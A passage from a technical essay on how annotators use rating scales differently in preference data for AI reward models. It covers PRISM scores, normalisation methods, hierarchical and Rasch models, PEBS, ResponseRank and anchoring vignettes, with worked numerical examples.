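| Height | Participants rate how tall they are, then give their actual height | 0.111 (0.102 to 0.178) |
| Weight | The same, with weight | 0.151 (0.115 to 0.229) |
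| Sliders | Participants set the size of their own steps on a chart | 0.105 (0.095 to 0.115) |

Kaiser and Lepinteur call these departures mild, which is true compared with the most distorted scale imaginable, but they matter more when the steps are used as margins. If half the steps have a size of 1.3 and the other half 0.7, C is only 0.10, yet the large steps are almost twice the size of the small ones. At a C of 0.15, with steps of 1.45 and 0.55, the large steps are more than two and a half times the size of the small ones.

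A developer couldn't fix this with a standard correction, because the methods give different answers about which steps are larger. The instruction experiment suggests that the numbers from 0 to 4 cover a slightly wider range than the higher numbers, while in the height data the top of the scale covers a wider range. In the slider task, 42% of participants said their steps were equal, 30% drew their own pattern, and the rest chose one of several ready-made curves.

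Kaiser and Lepinteur reran the regressions of 72 published papers on wellbeing and looked for the smallest reshaping of the scale that would change each result. A reshaping with C below 0.15 could reverse the sign of 18% of the estimates, but of almost none of the papers' main estimates that were statistically significant at the 5% level. Relative sizes were far more sensitive to reshaping, and the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could change by a factor of ten. If ratings of AI responses behave similarly, unequal steps will seldom change which response is rated higher, but they could greatly change the size of the difference, which is the information strength labels are supposed to add.

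None of this shows whether two people's scales match. Kaiser and Lepinteur assume for their analysis that everyone uses the scale in the same way, and three of their four methods produce one average curve for the whole sample. If half the participants had large steps at the bottom of the scale and half at the top, the average curve could be almost straight.

### What PRISM's scores show

The best-documented ratings of AI responses with annotator identities come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024). They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, most of whom then talked with 21 language models in a total of 8,011 conversations. Participants wrote their own prompts and had no guidelines on what makes a response good. For each opening prompt, they saw up to four responses from different models and placed each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".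 The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that earlier scores wouldn't influence later ones. The conversation then continued with the model the participant had rated highest, which gave two responses per turn.

Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because it lets people express intensity, but they acknowledge that its scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. The slider hid the numbers from participants, yet the scores still spike at 1, 50 and 100. The spike at 50 is particularly hard to interpret because it includes participants who didn't move the slider.

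In opening turns, most participants centred their scores near the middle of the scale or slightly above it and used more than half of its range. In later turns, scores from the same pool of people bunched together near the top. This was probably because they were now rating two similar responses from a model they had already picked as the best, not because everyone's use of the scale had changed within a few minutes. Comparing one person's opening scores with another's later ones would make the first seem demanding, with strong preferences, and the second easily pleased, with weak ones, even if the two people were identical.

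To rule out this explanation, we need to compare people who rated the same thing. PRISM wasn't designed to collect such ratings, but in 40 cases at least two participants happened to rate exactly the same response to the same prompt. In these cases, the highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Eight people's scores for one polite reply to "hello" ranged from 21 to 100. In another case, two people rated a greeting 94 and 93.

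For comparison, Kirk and colleagues looked at 44 cases in which one participant had scored the same response more than once, usually because two related models had given identical answers to a prompt. The average gap was 5.8 points and the median was 1. Scores therefore differ much more between people than they do from small errors in placing the slider. The comparison somewhat exaggerates this difference, though, because 14 of the 40 shared cases had three or more raters, which widens the range, and because a person who sees two identical answers side by side can match the scores.

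Differences in scale use are an obvious explanation for the different scores people gave "hello", since a greeting seems unlikely to offend anyone's values. They are a less obvious explanation for the scores of 71, 17 and 17 that three people gave the answer "yes" to the question "Does God exist?". Those people may use the slider in the same way but disagree about whether God exists, or about whether a chatbot should answer that question in one word.

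Kirk and colleagues discuss this ambiguity with an example. One participant gives two responses scores of 75 and 70, another gives them 5 and 20, and the pattern continues through all their conversations. If the pessimist only uses the slider differently, the right response is to normalise each score:

z = (score − that person's average score) / (standard deviation of that person's scores).

An annotator who gives every model low scores may be a harsh scorer, or may come from a community that all the models serve badly. In the second case, normalising the scores would erase a real complaint. PRISM's data reportedly can't separate the two explanations.

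Ranking the 21 models by raw or normalised scores gave practically the same order, with a rank correlation of 1.0. We'd expect this because software picks the models for each opening prompt at random and each model collects about 1,400 ratings, so severe and lenient people are spread evenly over the models. The paper's main ranking converts scores to wins and losses, which reduces the effect of people using the scale differently but doesn't remove it. Two scores within 5 points of each other count as a tie, so people who spread their scores narrowly will have more ties.

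In a separate analysis, PRISM uses average ratings to measure how well a model serves a population. Because this assumes that everyone uses the scores in the same way, the paper repeats the analysis with the share of conversations in which people chose the model, and finds similar results. These checks support PRISM's conclusions about models. Reward modeling is harder because nearly every prompt in PRISM has scores from only one person, so differences in how people use the scale can't average out for a given prompt.

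### Answers without a stable preference

Annotators may not always have a definite judgment to report, though we have assumed so far that they do and that only their reporting varies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of research in which people gave answers without holding opinions. In a classic 1964 study, Americans answered the same political questions at different times, and on several issues their earlier answers barely predicted their later ones.

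Ghafouri and colleagues call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. With a constructed preference, the annotator does form an opinion, but on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind, and might form a different one tomorrow. One PRISM participant gave the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and then 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. Other odd scores are measurement artifacts caused by confusion or inattention, as when someone gave 91 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

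Constructed preferences can also depend on the form of the question. In experiments from the 1970s, people chose one option over another and then gave a higher number to the option they had rejected. Adjusting for offset and slope can't reconcile such answers, because rescaling a person's ratings doesn't change how they rank the options.

To see how often people rate inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated. The scores, which run up to 100, differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). They also found gaps that large in 240 of 673 cases (36%) for the harm ratings in PluriHarms, which have the same maximum.

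The figure for PluriHarms overstates the problem. It covers seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four pairs differ in ways that should change the rating, such as the age of a child whom someone wants to deceive. For the other three, which they judged equivalent, 17% of answers differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at a bank and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. The two reactor prompts had average ratings of 80 and 65, so the wording shifted the group's ratings as a whole, beyond adding noise.

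In 44 cases, a PRISM participant gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, based on their own reading of the content. Because they selected the cases for their large gaps, the cases illustrate instability but can't be used to estimate how common it is. They also provide little evidence about stability over weeks or months, since PRISM took participants only 70 minutes on average.

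Planned repetition would be more informative, and it needn't be expensive. A developer could show each annotator a small set of items twice:

- Repeating an item in a later session reveals non-attitudes, and gives an estimate of the annotator's noise in rating points.
- Rewording an item without changing its meaning reveals preferences that depend on the phrasing.
- Swapping the order of two responses reveals annotators who favour a position on the screen.

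Repeated ratings can't detect an annotator who consistently answers a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both people would pass every test above. Ben would also pass if he added 20 points to every rating, because his second rating would be as inflated as his first.

Filtering annotators by a consistency check with a fixed cutoff would tend to keep those who spread their ratings least. With a cutoff of 15 points, a person whose two ratings are 20 points apart counts as inconsistent. If the same person rated closer to the midpoint, halving every distance, the gap would be 10 points and the person would pass.

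### Four explanations for one difference

Suppose Ann's ratings average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and Ben's average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. If scale use is linear, each rating is

rating = offset + slope × utility,

apart from noise. Let Ann's offset be 50 and her slope 10, which means the responses she rated had an average utility of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. At least four explanations fit Ben's numbers.

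| Explanation | Ben's offset and slope | Average and spread of Ben's utilities | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| He uses the scale differently | 10 and 20 | 2 and 1 | Ratings of things with a known or shared value |
| He rated different responses | 50 and 10 | 0 and 2 | Both people rating the same responses |
| He has different values | 50 and 10 | 0 and 2 | Choices between the same responses |
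| He cares more about each difference | 50 and 10 | 0 and 2 | A measure of what is at stake for him, outside the ratings |

The distributions are identical in every row, so no statistic calculated from them can show which row is correct. Measures of agreement are similarly ambiguous, because the imperfect agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators could come from differences in scale use, values or intensity, or from noise.

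Giving everyone the same items removes only the second explanation. It works best when the developer assigns the items, because people who choose to type "hello" or ask about God may differ from other participants. Choices can then reveal many differences in values. If Ann prefers X to Y and Ben consistently prefers Y to X, they disagree about more than how to use the scale. But if they rank everything the same way and Ben's ratings are more spread out, he may have stronger preferences or just use the scale differently.

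Randomising the scale is one way to isolate how people use it. Kaiser and Lepinteur gave a random half of their participants the instruction about equal steps. The two halves had the same underlying satisfaction on average, so any systematic difference in their answers had to come from reporting. An AI developer could do the same with different labels or instructions. This would show how much the format affects a group's answers, but not which individuals use extreme words.

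To compare how individuals use a scale, we need questions with answers that someone can check. If two people are both 175 cm tall and rate their height as 5 and 7, they use the scale differently, though they may just be comparing themselves with different people. Samuelsson and colleagues list height questions as one possible test of comparability, along with the fictional descriptions and calibration questions that Benjamin and colleagues have studied on a larger scale. The pilot by Samuelsson and colleagues had 128 participants, too few to estimate how comparable people's answers are. All these methods work only if people use the scale the same way on the test questions as on the ones that matter, even when the tasks are as different as rating one's height and rating an essay.

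Telling strong preferences from wide use of the scale requires a second measure of strength from the same person. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years later and had each talk with four models, two of which were personalised to that participant. Participants ranked the models, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. Ann's four models would differ somewhat from Ben's, but each person's ratings and payment amounts concern the same models. If Ben's ratings were twice as spread out as Ann's but his payment amounts were not, he would more likely be using the scale more widely than feeling more strongly. If his payment amounts were also twice as spread out, he might care more or have more money.

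The PRISM-X ratings use the same "Terrible" to "Perfect" slider as the original dataset, so they could help show whether the centre and spread of a person's ratings persist for two years. The models had changed by then, and participants were rating whole conversations instead of single responses, so a shift in someone's scores could have several causes. But if people kept their relative positions despite those changes, it would be good evidence of a stable personal trait, whether in how they use the scale or in how much they like AI responses.

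## Can differences in scale use be removed with the ratings alone?

A developer can remove differences in scale use by assuming that annotators' true judgments have something in common, such as the same average, but can't check that assumption from the ratings alone. Brown and Daniel (1990) reviewed the standard corrections in *Scaling of Ratings*, written for the United States Forest Service, whose researchers used ratings to measure the beauty of forest scenes. They acknowledge that when two people's ratings are linearly related, researchers can't tell from the ratings whether the two perceive the scenes differently or apply different standards. They generally assume that the standards differ, which they call a theoretical position. This assumption is harder to defend for preferences, because a developer also wants to know how much people care.

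### Subtracting each annotator's mean

The simplest correction removes a person's offset:

adjusted rating = rating − that person's average rating.

Subtracting each person's average rating assumes that everyone found the responses they rated equally good on average. It therefore treats anyone who gives low ratings as a harsh rater, even if that person was shown responses they found worse. The subtraction also leaves the gap between two ratings by the same person unchanged, so it doesn't remove differences in how widely people spread their ratings.

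Researchers who study personal values, such as security or tradition, routinely subtract each person's mean rating from their ratings. In *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, Borg and Bardi (2016) tested whether this discards real information. Using a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, they checked how well the value ratings predicted eight other answers, including health and religiousness. The unadjusted ratings gave the strongest correlations. For example, people's ratings of self-direction correlated at 0.23 with having a sense of direction in life, but at only 0.11 after the subtraction. The mean rating alone correlated at 0.22, and Borg and Bardi suggest that it partly measures how far values guide a person's life.

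However, the other answers were also self-reports. Someone who tends to agree with everything will rate all values as important and also agree with "I am always optimistic about my future". The survey therefore shows that subtracting the mean discards something predictive, but that could be either a real attitude or a habit of agreeing that affects both sets of answers.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

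Standardising, as Kirk and colleagues did with PRISM's scores, also divides by each person's standard deviation to remove differences in spread. Brown and Daniel show that this makes two people's scores identical whenever their ratings of the same items are perfectly correlated. Two people who perceive the items identically and each use equal steps therefore get the same standardised scores, even if one used a six-point scale and the other a ten-point scale. The result depends on everyone's true judgments having the same average and spread.

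When that assumption is false, standardising can erase a real difference in intensity. This can happen if Ann and Ben use the scale identically, so that a point means the same benefit to both, but Ann cares four times as much about the differences between three responses.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ratings | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Ben's ratings | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Total of the ratings | 115 | 100 | 85 |
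| Ann, standardised | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Ben, standardised | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Total, standardised | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X should win easily, but after standardising, the three responses tie. The correction treats Ann's wider spread as a habit of using big numbers.

Standardising can also create a difference where there was none. This time, suppose Ann and Ben agree about every response and use the scale the same way. Both rate response R at 60 and response S at 50, but the third response Ann sees is mediocre, while the third Ben sees is terrible.

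| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | R, minus the mean | R's lead over S, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60, 50, 40 | 50 | 8.2 | 10 | 1.22 |
| Ben | 60, 50, 10 | 40 | 21.6 | 20 | 0.46 |

Ann now seems to prefer R to S more than two and a half times as strongly as Ben does. Subtracting the mean alone would have preserved the 10-point gap between R and S, but it would have made Ben seem to like R more than Ann does. If the developer assigns responses at random, these distortions shrink as each person rates more responses. But they persist if people choose their own prompts, as PRISM's participants did, because someone who always asks easy questions will keep seeing similar answers.

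Brown and Daniel report that replacing simple averages with more sophisticated scores rarely changed their conclusions about forest scenes. Those conclusions, like PRISM's ranking of models, rest on averages over many people, whereas a reward model is often trained on only one person's rating of a given response.

A third correction in Brown and Daniel's review fits each person's ratings to the group's averages by linear regression. It gives more influence to people who agree with the group and can reverse the ratings of someone who disagrees strongly. In one example, an observer rates five scenes 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, while the group's averages rise from the first scene to the last. The adjusted scores are 3.36, 2.92, 3.36, 3.79 and 4.23, so the observer's least favourite scene gets the highest score. Reversing the ratings helps if the observer misread the direction of the scale, but it would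 count an annotator who sincerely disagreed with the majority as agreeing with it.

### Hierarchical models of scale use

Standardising treats a person's mean and standard deviation as exact, even when they come from a handful of ratings. A hierarchical model instead estimates everyone's scale use together and uses the population's typical habits to inform each person's estimate. *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity* (Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, 2001) developed a well-known version and applied it to a customer satisfaction survey. The data, published as *customerSat*, contain 1,811 people's ratings from 1 to 10 on ten questions about a Yellow Pages advertising product.

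McCulloch and Rossi give the equations in the documentation for their software. Each person has an unobserved answer to each question:

answer = question's average + personal shift + personal spread × opinion.

Suppose a question's average is 6. An annotator with no shift and a spread of 1 who holds an opinion of +1 has an answer of 7, and so does an annotator with a shift of −1 and a spread of 2 who holds the same opinion. If both held an opinion of −1 instead, their answers would be 5 and 3. A set of cut-points, the same for everyone, then turns each answer into a rating. The gaps between cut-points can grow or shrink steadily along the scale.

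The model can separate habits from opinions because it assumes that opinions follow the same distribution for everyone, apart from the personal shift and spread. A customer with unusually strong opinions about all ten questions therefore looks like someone who uses the scale widely. Similarly, a customer who is pleased with the whole product rates everything high, and so does one who likes high numbers. The model allows for both, since opinions on different questions can be correlated, but the ratings give little basis for distinguishing them. This is because moving some of the variation from the personal shifts into a component shared by all of a person's opinions leaves the averages and covariances of the unobserved answers unchanged.

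Rossi and colleagues report that the correction greatly changed the correlations between questions and that the adjusted ratings were more closely related to what customers bought. The link to purchases is better evidence than a correlation with other survey answers, because a habit of using high numbers doesn't directly affect what people buy. It suggests that much of what the model removed from this survey was scale use. But for the values survey, removing each person's average made predictions worse, so a developer can't assume that a correction validated on one kind of rating will suit another.

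McCulloch and Rossi warn against using the model when each person has answered only a few questions. The model also assumes that everyone answers the same questions, but annotators often rate different responses.

### Many-facet Rasch models

Many-facet Rasch models can handle annotators who rate different, overlapping sets of items. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain the model with a dataset of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions about hatefulness. For two neighbouring answers, k − 1 and k, the model is

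log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for k.

Here severity means reluctance to call a comment hateful. Suppose the hatefulness is 2, the difficulty is 0 and the threshold is 1. A rater with a severity of 0 chooses the higher answer about 2.7 times as often as the lower one, while a rater with a severity of 1 chooses the two equally often. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the same structure to ratings of summaries, with summary quality in place of hatefulness.

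The model assumes that each comment has one true hatefulness, the same for every rater. It also gives each rater only a shift, with no personal slope, so it can't correct for someone who favours the ends of the scale. Researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as a sign of a problem with the raters or the questions, not as a reason to add parameters. In the hate speech dataset, for instance, the five answers to the genocide question were merged into two because people's thresholds were out of order. A developer who followed this tradition could flag an annotator with unusually spread-out ratings, but would still have to decide whether that person's strong preferences were genuine.

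Shifting a scale can't remove every difference in how it is used, as Sachdeva and Boudol's comparison of people with nine language models shows. They fitted one scale to the people's ratings and another to the language models', and the two scales put the comments in much the same order (rank correlation 0.92). They then shifted one scale so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. The questions about respect, attacks and insults were spaced similarly on the two scales, but those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale.

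For preferences, the main difficulty is the assumption that annotators share a true value for each response. If Ann likes response X and Ben doesn't, a Rasch model can treat the disagreement only as a difference in severity or as random variation. Its unit also depends on the assumption that all annotators have the same slope and the same amount of noise.

### PEBS: predicting each person's ratings

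Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies similar ideas to reward models. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it has three steps.

1. Train one reward model on everyone's choices. Raj used an open language model with seven billion parameters and choices from PRISM.
2. For each annotator, fit the line rating = offset + slope × reward to some of that person's ratings. The slope is the number of rating points the person adds for each extra unit of reward.
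3. Pull each person's offset and slope towards the population's average, more strongly when the person's own estimates are less certain. This is the shrinkage.

For the slope, the third step uses

final slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope, with w = V / (V + U).

V is the variance of true slopes across people, and U is the uncertainty of this person's estimate. To estimate V, the method subtracts the part due to estimation error from the variance of the fitted slopes. On PRISM, V was about 26. If the rewards of the rated responses have a variance of 1, U is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. The table shows the results for someone whose own slope is 20 when the average is 10.

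| Ratings from this person | Weight on own slope | Final slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 12.2 |
| 21 | 50% | 15.0 |
| 144 | 87% | 18.7 |

Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants by fitting each person's line to four-fifths of their ratings and predicting the rest. The errors below are root mean square errors in rating points, which count large misses more heavily.

| Prediction | Error | Change |
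|---|---|---|
| Reward without any fitted line | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate lines, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The improvement is reliable but modest, since predictions are still off by about 23 points. The improvement falls to 7.55% when the method predicts people's later ratings from their earlier ones, and to 5.88% for ratings from held-out conversations. PEBS needs at least five ratings from a person to beat the single line, and does worse than the line with about three.

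Most of the gain comes from the offsets. Correcting only offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, and correcting only slopes reduces it by 0.74%. The offset gain appears even when Raj shuffles the rewards to remove their information, because it depends only on who tends to give high ratings. But the offset cancels in the difference between one person's ratings of two responses to the same prompt. The slope determines how large that person's preferences look, and correcting it barely helps to predict ratings. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, correcting offsets or slopes alone increases the error, while correcting both reduces it by 9.66%.

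PEBS doesn't change which of two responses a person is predicted to prefer, as long as the slope is positive. The predictions matched people's choices 68.34% of the time, whether everyone shared one line or each person had their own. The Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on the size of reward differences, improved by 5.7% on average, but the typical pair hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from a minority of people with unusual offsets.

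The method improved predictions for 71.9% of people and worsened them for the other 28.1%. Shrinkage works well on average because most extreme estimates are partly due to chance, but it misrepresents someone who really is extreme. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, so if members of a minority group rate less often, their differences from the majority will shrink most. Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities whenever a decision depends on unusual raters. Correcting by demographic group wouldn't be a substitute, because only gender, of the six characteristics tested (including age, education and politics), was reliably related to offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

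PEBS barely helped on MultiPref, the dataset closest to strength labels, in which annotators say whether one response is clearly or slightly better than the other. Raj's formula, which uses a small pilot to forecast the gain, was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four other datasets. For MultiPref it predicted 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%. Raj explains that the method assumes normally distributed variation, which a few ordered labels don't have. A version designed for such labels might still achieve less than PEBS did on PRISM, because most of the gain on PRISM came from offsets, which matter little in comparisons.

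### From predicted ratings to a common scale

PEBS starts with a shared reward and predicts the rating each person would give. To put annotators on one scale, a developer would have to run the formula backwards:

reward = (rating − offset) / slope.

If Ann's slope is 10 and Ben's is 20, a 10-point gap from Ann and a 20-point gap from Ben both become a reward difference of 1. This is correct if both people feel the same difference and Ben reports it in larger numbers. But if they use the scale identically and Ben cares twice as much, dividing by his slope removes the difference in intensity that the developer wanted to measure.

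A person's slope also depends on how well the shared reward matches their values. In a simple regression,

slope = correlation between ratings and rewards × (standard deviation of ratings / standard deviation of rewards).

Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and Ben and a third annotator, Cara, both have ratings with a standard deviation of 20. Ben's ratings correlate with the reward at 0.9, so his slope is 18. Cara wants different things from a response, and her correlation is 0.1, so her slope is 2. Inverting the formula divides a rating gap by the slope, so a 20-point gap becomes a reward difference of 1.1 for Ben and 10 for Cara. Shrinkage would reduce the contrast, but Cara would still gain influence only because she disagrees with the shared reward. Brown and Daniel's regression, which predicts the group's averages from the individual's ratings, would instead give her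 almost no influence.

Raj attributes most of the slope variation on PRISM to differences in people's values, citing a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6. This ratio shows that slopes vary far more than rating noise would produce, but it can't by itself distinguish values from intensity or scale use, since all three would make people's slopes differ reliably. If Raj is right, though, people's slopes mostly reflect what they want, and dividing by them would not put annotators on a common scale.

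Raj also reports that reinforcement learning remained stable with PEBS rewards, whereas with ordinary rewards it broke down once the language model had moved a certain distance from the original. In another experiment, Raj relabelled pairs of responses using the corrected rewards and trained new models on them, which raised accuracy at predicting unseen people's choices by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gain is hard to attribute to the correction of scale use, because a positive slope can't change which response in a pair has the higher reward for a given annotator. It may come instead from replacing people's original choices with a reward model's judgments.

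### ResponseRank: using only the order of each person's preferences

ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts comparisons into groups within which a signal of strength should mean the same thing, such as all comparisons by one annotator. It uses only the order of the signals in each group, so it avoids estimating anyone's offset or slope. If Ben marks one pair "much better" and another "slightly better", the method learns that the first difference is larger for him, but not by how much, and it never ranks his labels against Ann's.

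The training loss rewards a model for reproducing each group's ranking. Let d₁ be the reward difference for the stronger preference and d₂ the difference for the weaker one, each measured in favour of the chosen response. An artificial entry with a difference of zero goes at the bottom of the list. The loss is then

−log(e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1)) − log(e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)).

The first fraction is the probability that the stronger preference ranks first among the three entries, and the second is the probability that the weaker preference then ranks above the zero entry. If the reward model gives the stronger preference a difference of 2 and the weaker one a difference of 1, the loss is 0.72. If it swaps them, the loss is 1.53, although it still predicts both choices correctly. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be 0.44 in both cases. When a group contains only one comparison, the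 ranking loss becomes the Bradley-Terry loss, so a developer can mix labelled and unlabelled data.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on simulated choices, using simulated response times to indicate preference strength. They randomly divided each set of 50 comparisons into five groups and multiplied the times in each group by a different random number, much as annotators might stretch or compress a rating scale. In the version below, the simulated people made no errors. The correlation is between the true and learned sizes of utility differences.

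| Training method | Correlation, groups differ | Choices predicted, groups differ | Correlation, groups alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 0.53 | 77.7% | 0.52 |
| Ranking within groups | 0.67 | 82.1% | 0.66 |
| One ranking across all groups | 0.42 | 73.3% | 0.65 |
| Ranking by shuffled times | 0.27 | 69.0% | 0.30 |

When the groups' scales differed, pooling them into one ranking did worse than training on choices alone, according to the paper's tables, although its text describes the pooled version as slightly above that baseline. When the scales were the same, pooling did about as well as separate rankings. Ranking within groups therefore has little downside when people use a scale alike, and it prevents considerable harm when they don't. Its advantage over choices alone was smaller with noisier response times, at 0.56 against 0.50.

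All the simulated groups shared one utility function, so any difference between their signals was a difference in scale use. Results with real annotators were less encouraging. In MultiPref, four of the 227 crowdworkers judged each pair. Ranking each worker's "clear" preferences above their "slight" ones raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points over using choices alone, a gain that could be due to chance. With only two labels, each ranking needs a clear and a slight preference from the same person, which limits how much of the data the method can use.

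The score rose by 3.0 points when Kaufmann and colleagues instead ranked pairs by how many of the four workers agreed, without grouping the comparisons by worker. The clearest gain on real data therefore came from agreement among workers, which doesn't measure the strength of any individual's preference.

### What sets each annotator's weight?

ResponseRank uses only order, so many differences in scale use don't affect it. Ben could replace "slightly better" and "much better" with any two labels in the same order, and his ranking would stay the same. But the method still has to resolve disagreements between annotators.

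Suppose Ann calls response A "much better" than B and C "slightly better" than D, while Ben calls C "much better" than D and B "slightly better" than A. If only their choices counted, A and B would tie. Fitting the ranking loss to all four labels gives A a reward 0.94 higher than B's, because the pair they disagree on is Ann's stronger preference and Ben's weaker one. If Ben cared ten times as much as Ann about everything, his ranking of the two pairs would be the same, and so would the result.

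ResponseRank thus compares people by where a preference ranks among each person's own preferences. This is much like Gerasimou's rule for allocating tickets, though Kaufmann and colleagues don't present it as a rule for resolving conflicts. The loss also assumes the same amount of randomness in everyone's rankings, and people who label more pairs have more influence. Even a perfect ranking of all Ben's preferences by strength would not determine the unit of his utility scale. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine a person's utilities only up to a linear transformation.

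Position in a list also depends on which prompts a person labels. Suppose Ann judges answers about drug doses and Ben judges limericks. Her weakest preference may matter more to her than his strongest does to him, yet hers goes at the bottom of her list and his goes at the top of his. The shared reward function can correct for this only where the training comparisons connect the two kinds of response. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing utilities across the two.

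## Can shared reference items put annotators on one scale?

Corrections based on the ratings alone have to assume that annotators' true judgments have the same average or spread. A developer can instead give everyone a few reference items and assume only that those items have the same true value for each person. If that assumption holds, any difference between Ann's and Ben's ratings of a reference item comes from noise or from how they use the scale. Survey researchers have used reference items for more than twenty years, mostly to compare people's reports about their health, happiness and political influence.

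### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The same people then answered the question for five fictional characters who lack clean drinking water, each described in a short text called an anchoring vignette. At one extreme, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. At the other, Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and keeps quiet.

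Alison has the same amount of say whoever reads about her, so differences in people's answers about her reveal their scale use. If ratings are continuous and free of noise, two vignettes are enough to correct a person's rating:

corrected rating = (own rating − rating of low vignette) / (rating of high vignette − rating of low vignette).

Suppose Ann and Ben use a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Own rating | Rating of Moses | Rating of Alison | Corrected rating |
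|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 20 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.75 |

Ann rates herself higher than Ben rates himself, but she places herself only halfway from Moses to Alison, while Ben places himself three-quarters of the way. The formula removes both offset and slope, because adding the same constant to all three of a person's ratings, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the result.

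Because there are only five possible answers, King and colleagues instead record where each person's answer about themselves falls among their answers about the vignettes. An answer below the one for Moses counts as 1, an answer level with it as 2, one between Moses and the next character as 3, and so on up to 11 for an answer above Alison's. This method uses only the order of a person's answers, so the steps of the scale needn't be equal. It loses precision when someone gives two characters the same answer or puts them in an unexpected order.

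Before the correction, the 430 Chinese respondents reported more say than the 551 Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party from power. After the correction, the Mexicans ranked higher, and 40% of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below Moses. Nobody has a direct measure of how much say these people had, but the corrected result fits what is known about the two political systems.

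King and colleagues also offer a statistical model that uses the vignette answers to estimate how thresholds vary with respondents' measured characteristics. Only some respondents then have to rate the vignettes, which saves money. This approach would be less useful for annotators, because the model can adjust only for threshold differences that those characteristics predict.

### Do people read and rate vignettes alike?

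The method depends on two assumptions:

- **Vignette equivalence:** apart from random error, everyone perceives the same level of political say in a given vignette. This fails if some readers think a character's influence comes from elections and others think it comes from personal connections.
- **Response consistency:** each person uses the scale in the same way for the characters as for themselves. This fails if Ben demands more influence before describing his own say as "a lot" than he demands for Alison's.

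Researchers can test vignette equivalence by checking whether the perceived distance between two vignettes depends on the reader's age, sex or education. To test response consistency, they need objective measures, such as walking speed and grip strength for mobility. They can then estimate people's thresholds once from the vignettes and once by comparing self-ratings with the objective measures, and check whether the two sets of thresholds match.

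Both assumptions have often failed these tests. *Slipping anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues, 2011) rejected both for physical and cognitive functioning among older people in England, although a weaker test did not reject response consistency for cognition. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) studied people aged 50 and over at sites in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some of them, and the paper concluded that vignettes couldn't correct comparisons across these countries. Its evidence on response consistency is more limited, since only three sites had objective measures, covering 293 people for mobility and 373 for cognition.

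The average ratings from two of these sites show how hard the failures are to repair. Participants rated how much difficulty each character had in moving around, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The gap between the average ratings of the second and third characters was 1.33 points in Ghana and 0.60 in Indonesia. Between the fourth and fifth characters, it was 0.75 in Ghana and 1.02 in Indonesia. No single offset and slope can turn one site's averages into the other's, because Ghana's gap is larger for the first pair and smaller for the second. Participants at the two sites may have pictured the characters differently, or their thresholds may have been spaced differently.

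Vignettes are riskier still when they invite a value judgment. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes vignettes from PISA 2012, an international study of school students, in which students judged whether fictional teachers were concerned about their students' learning. The most supportive teacher sets mathematics homework every other day, and the others set it once a week. A student who thinks frequent homework is pointless might give her a low rating while using the scale as classmates do. A correction would then treat that student's opinion as a habit of giving low ratings.

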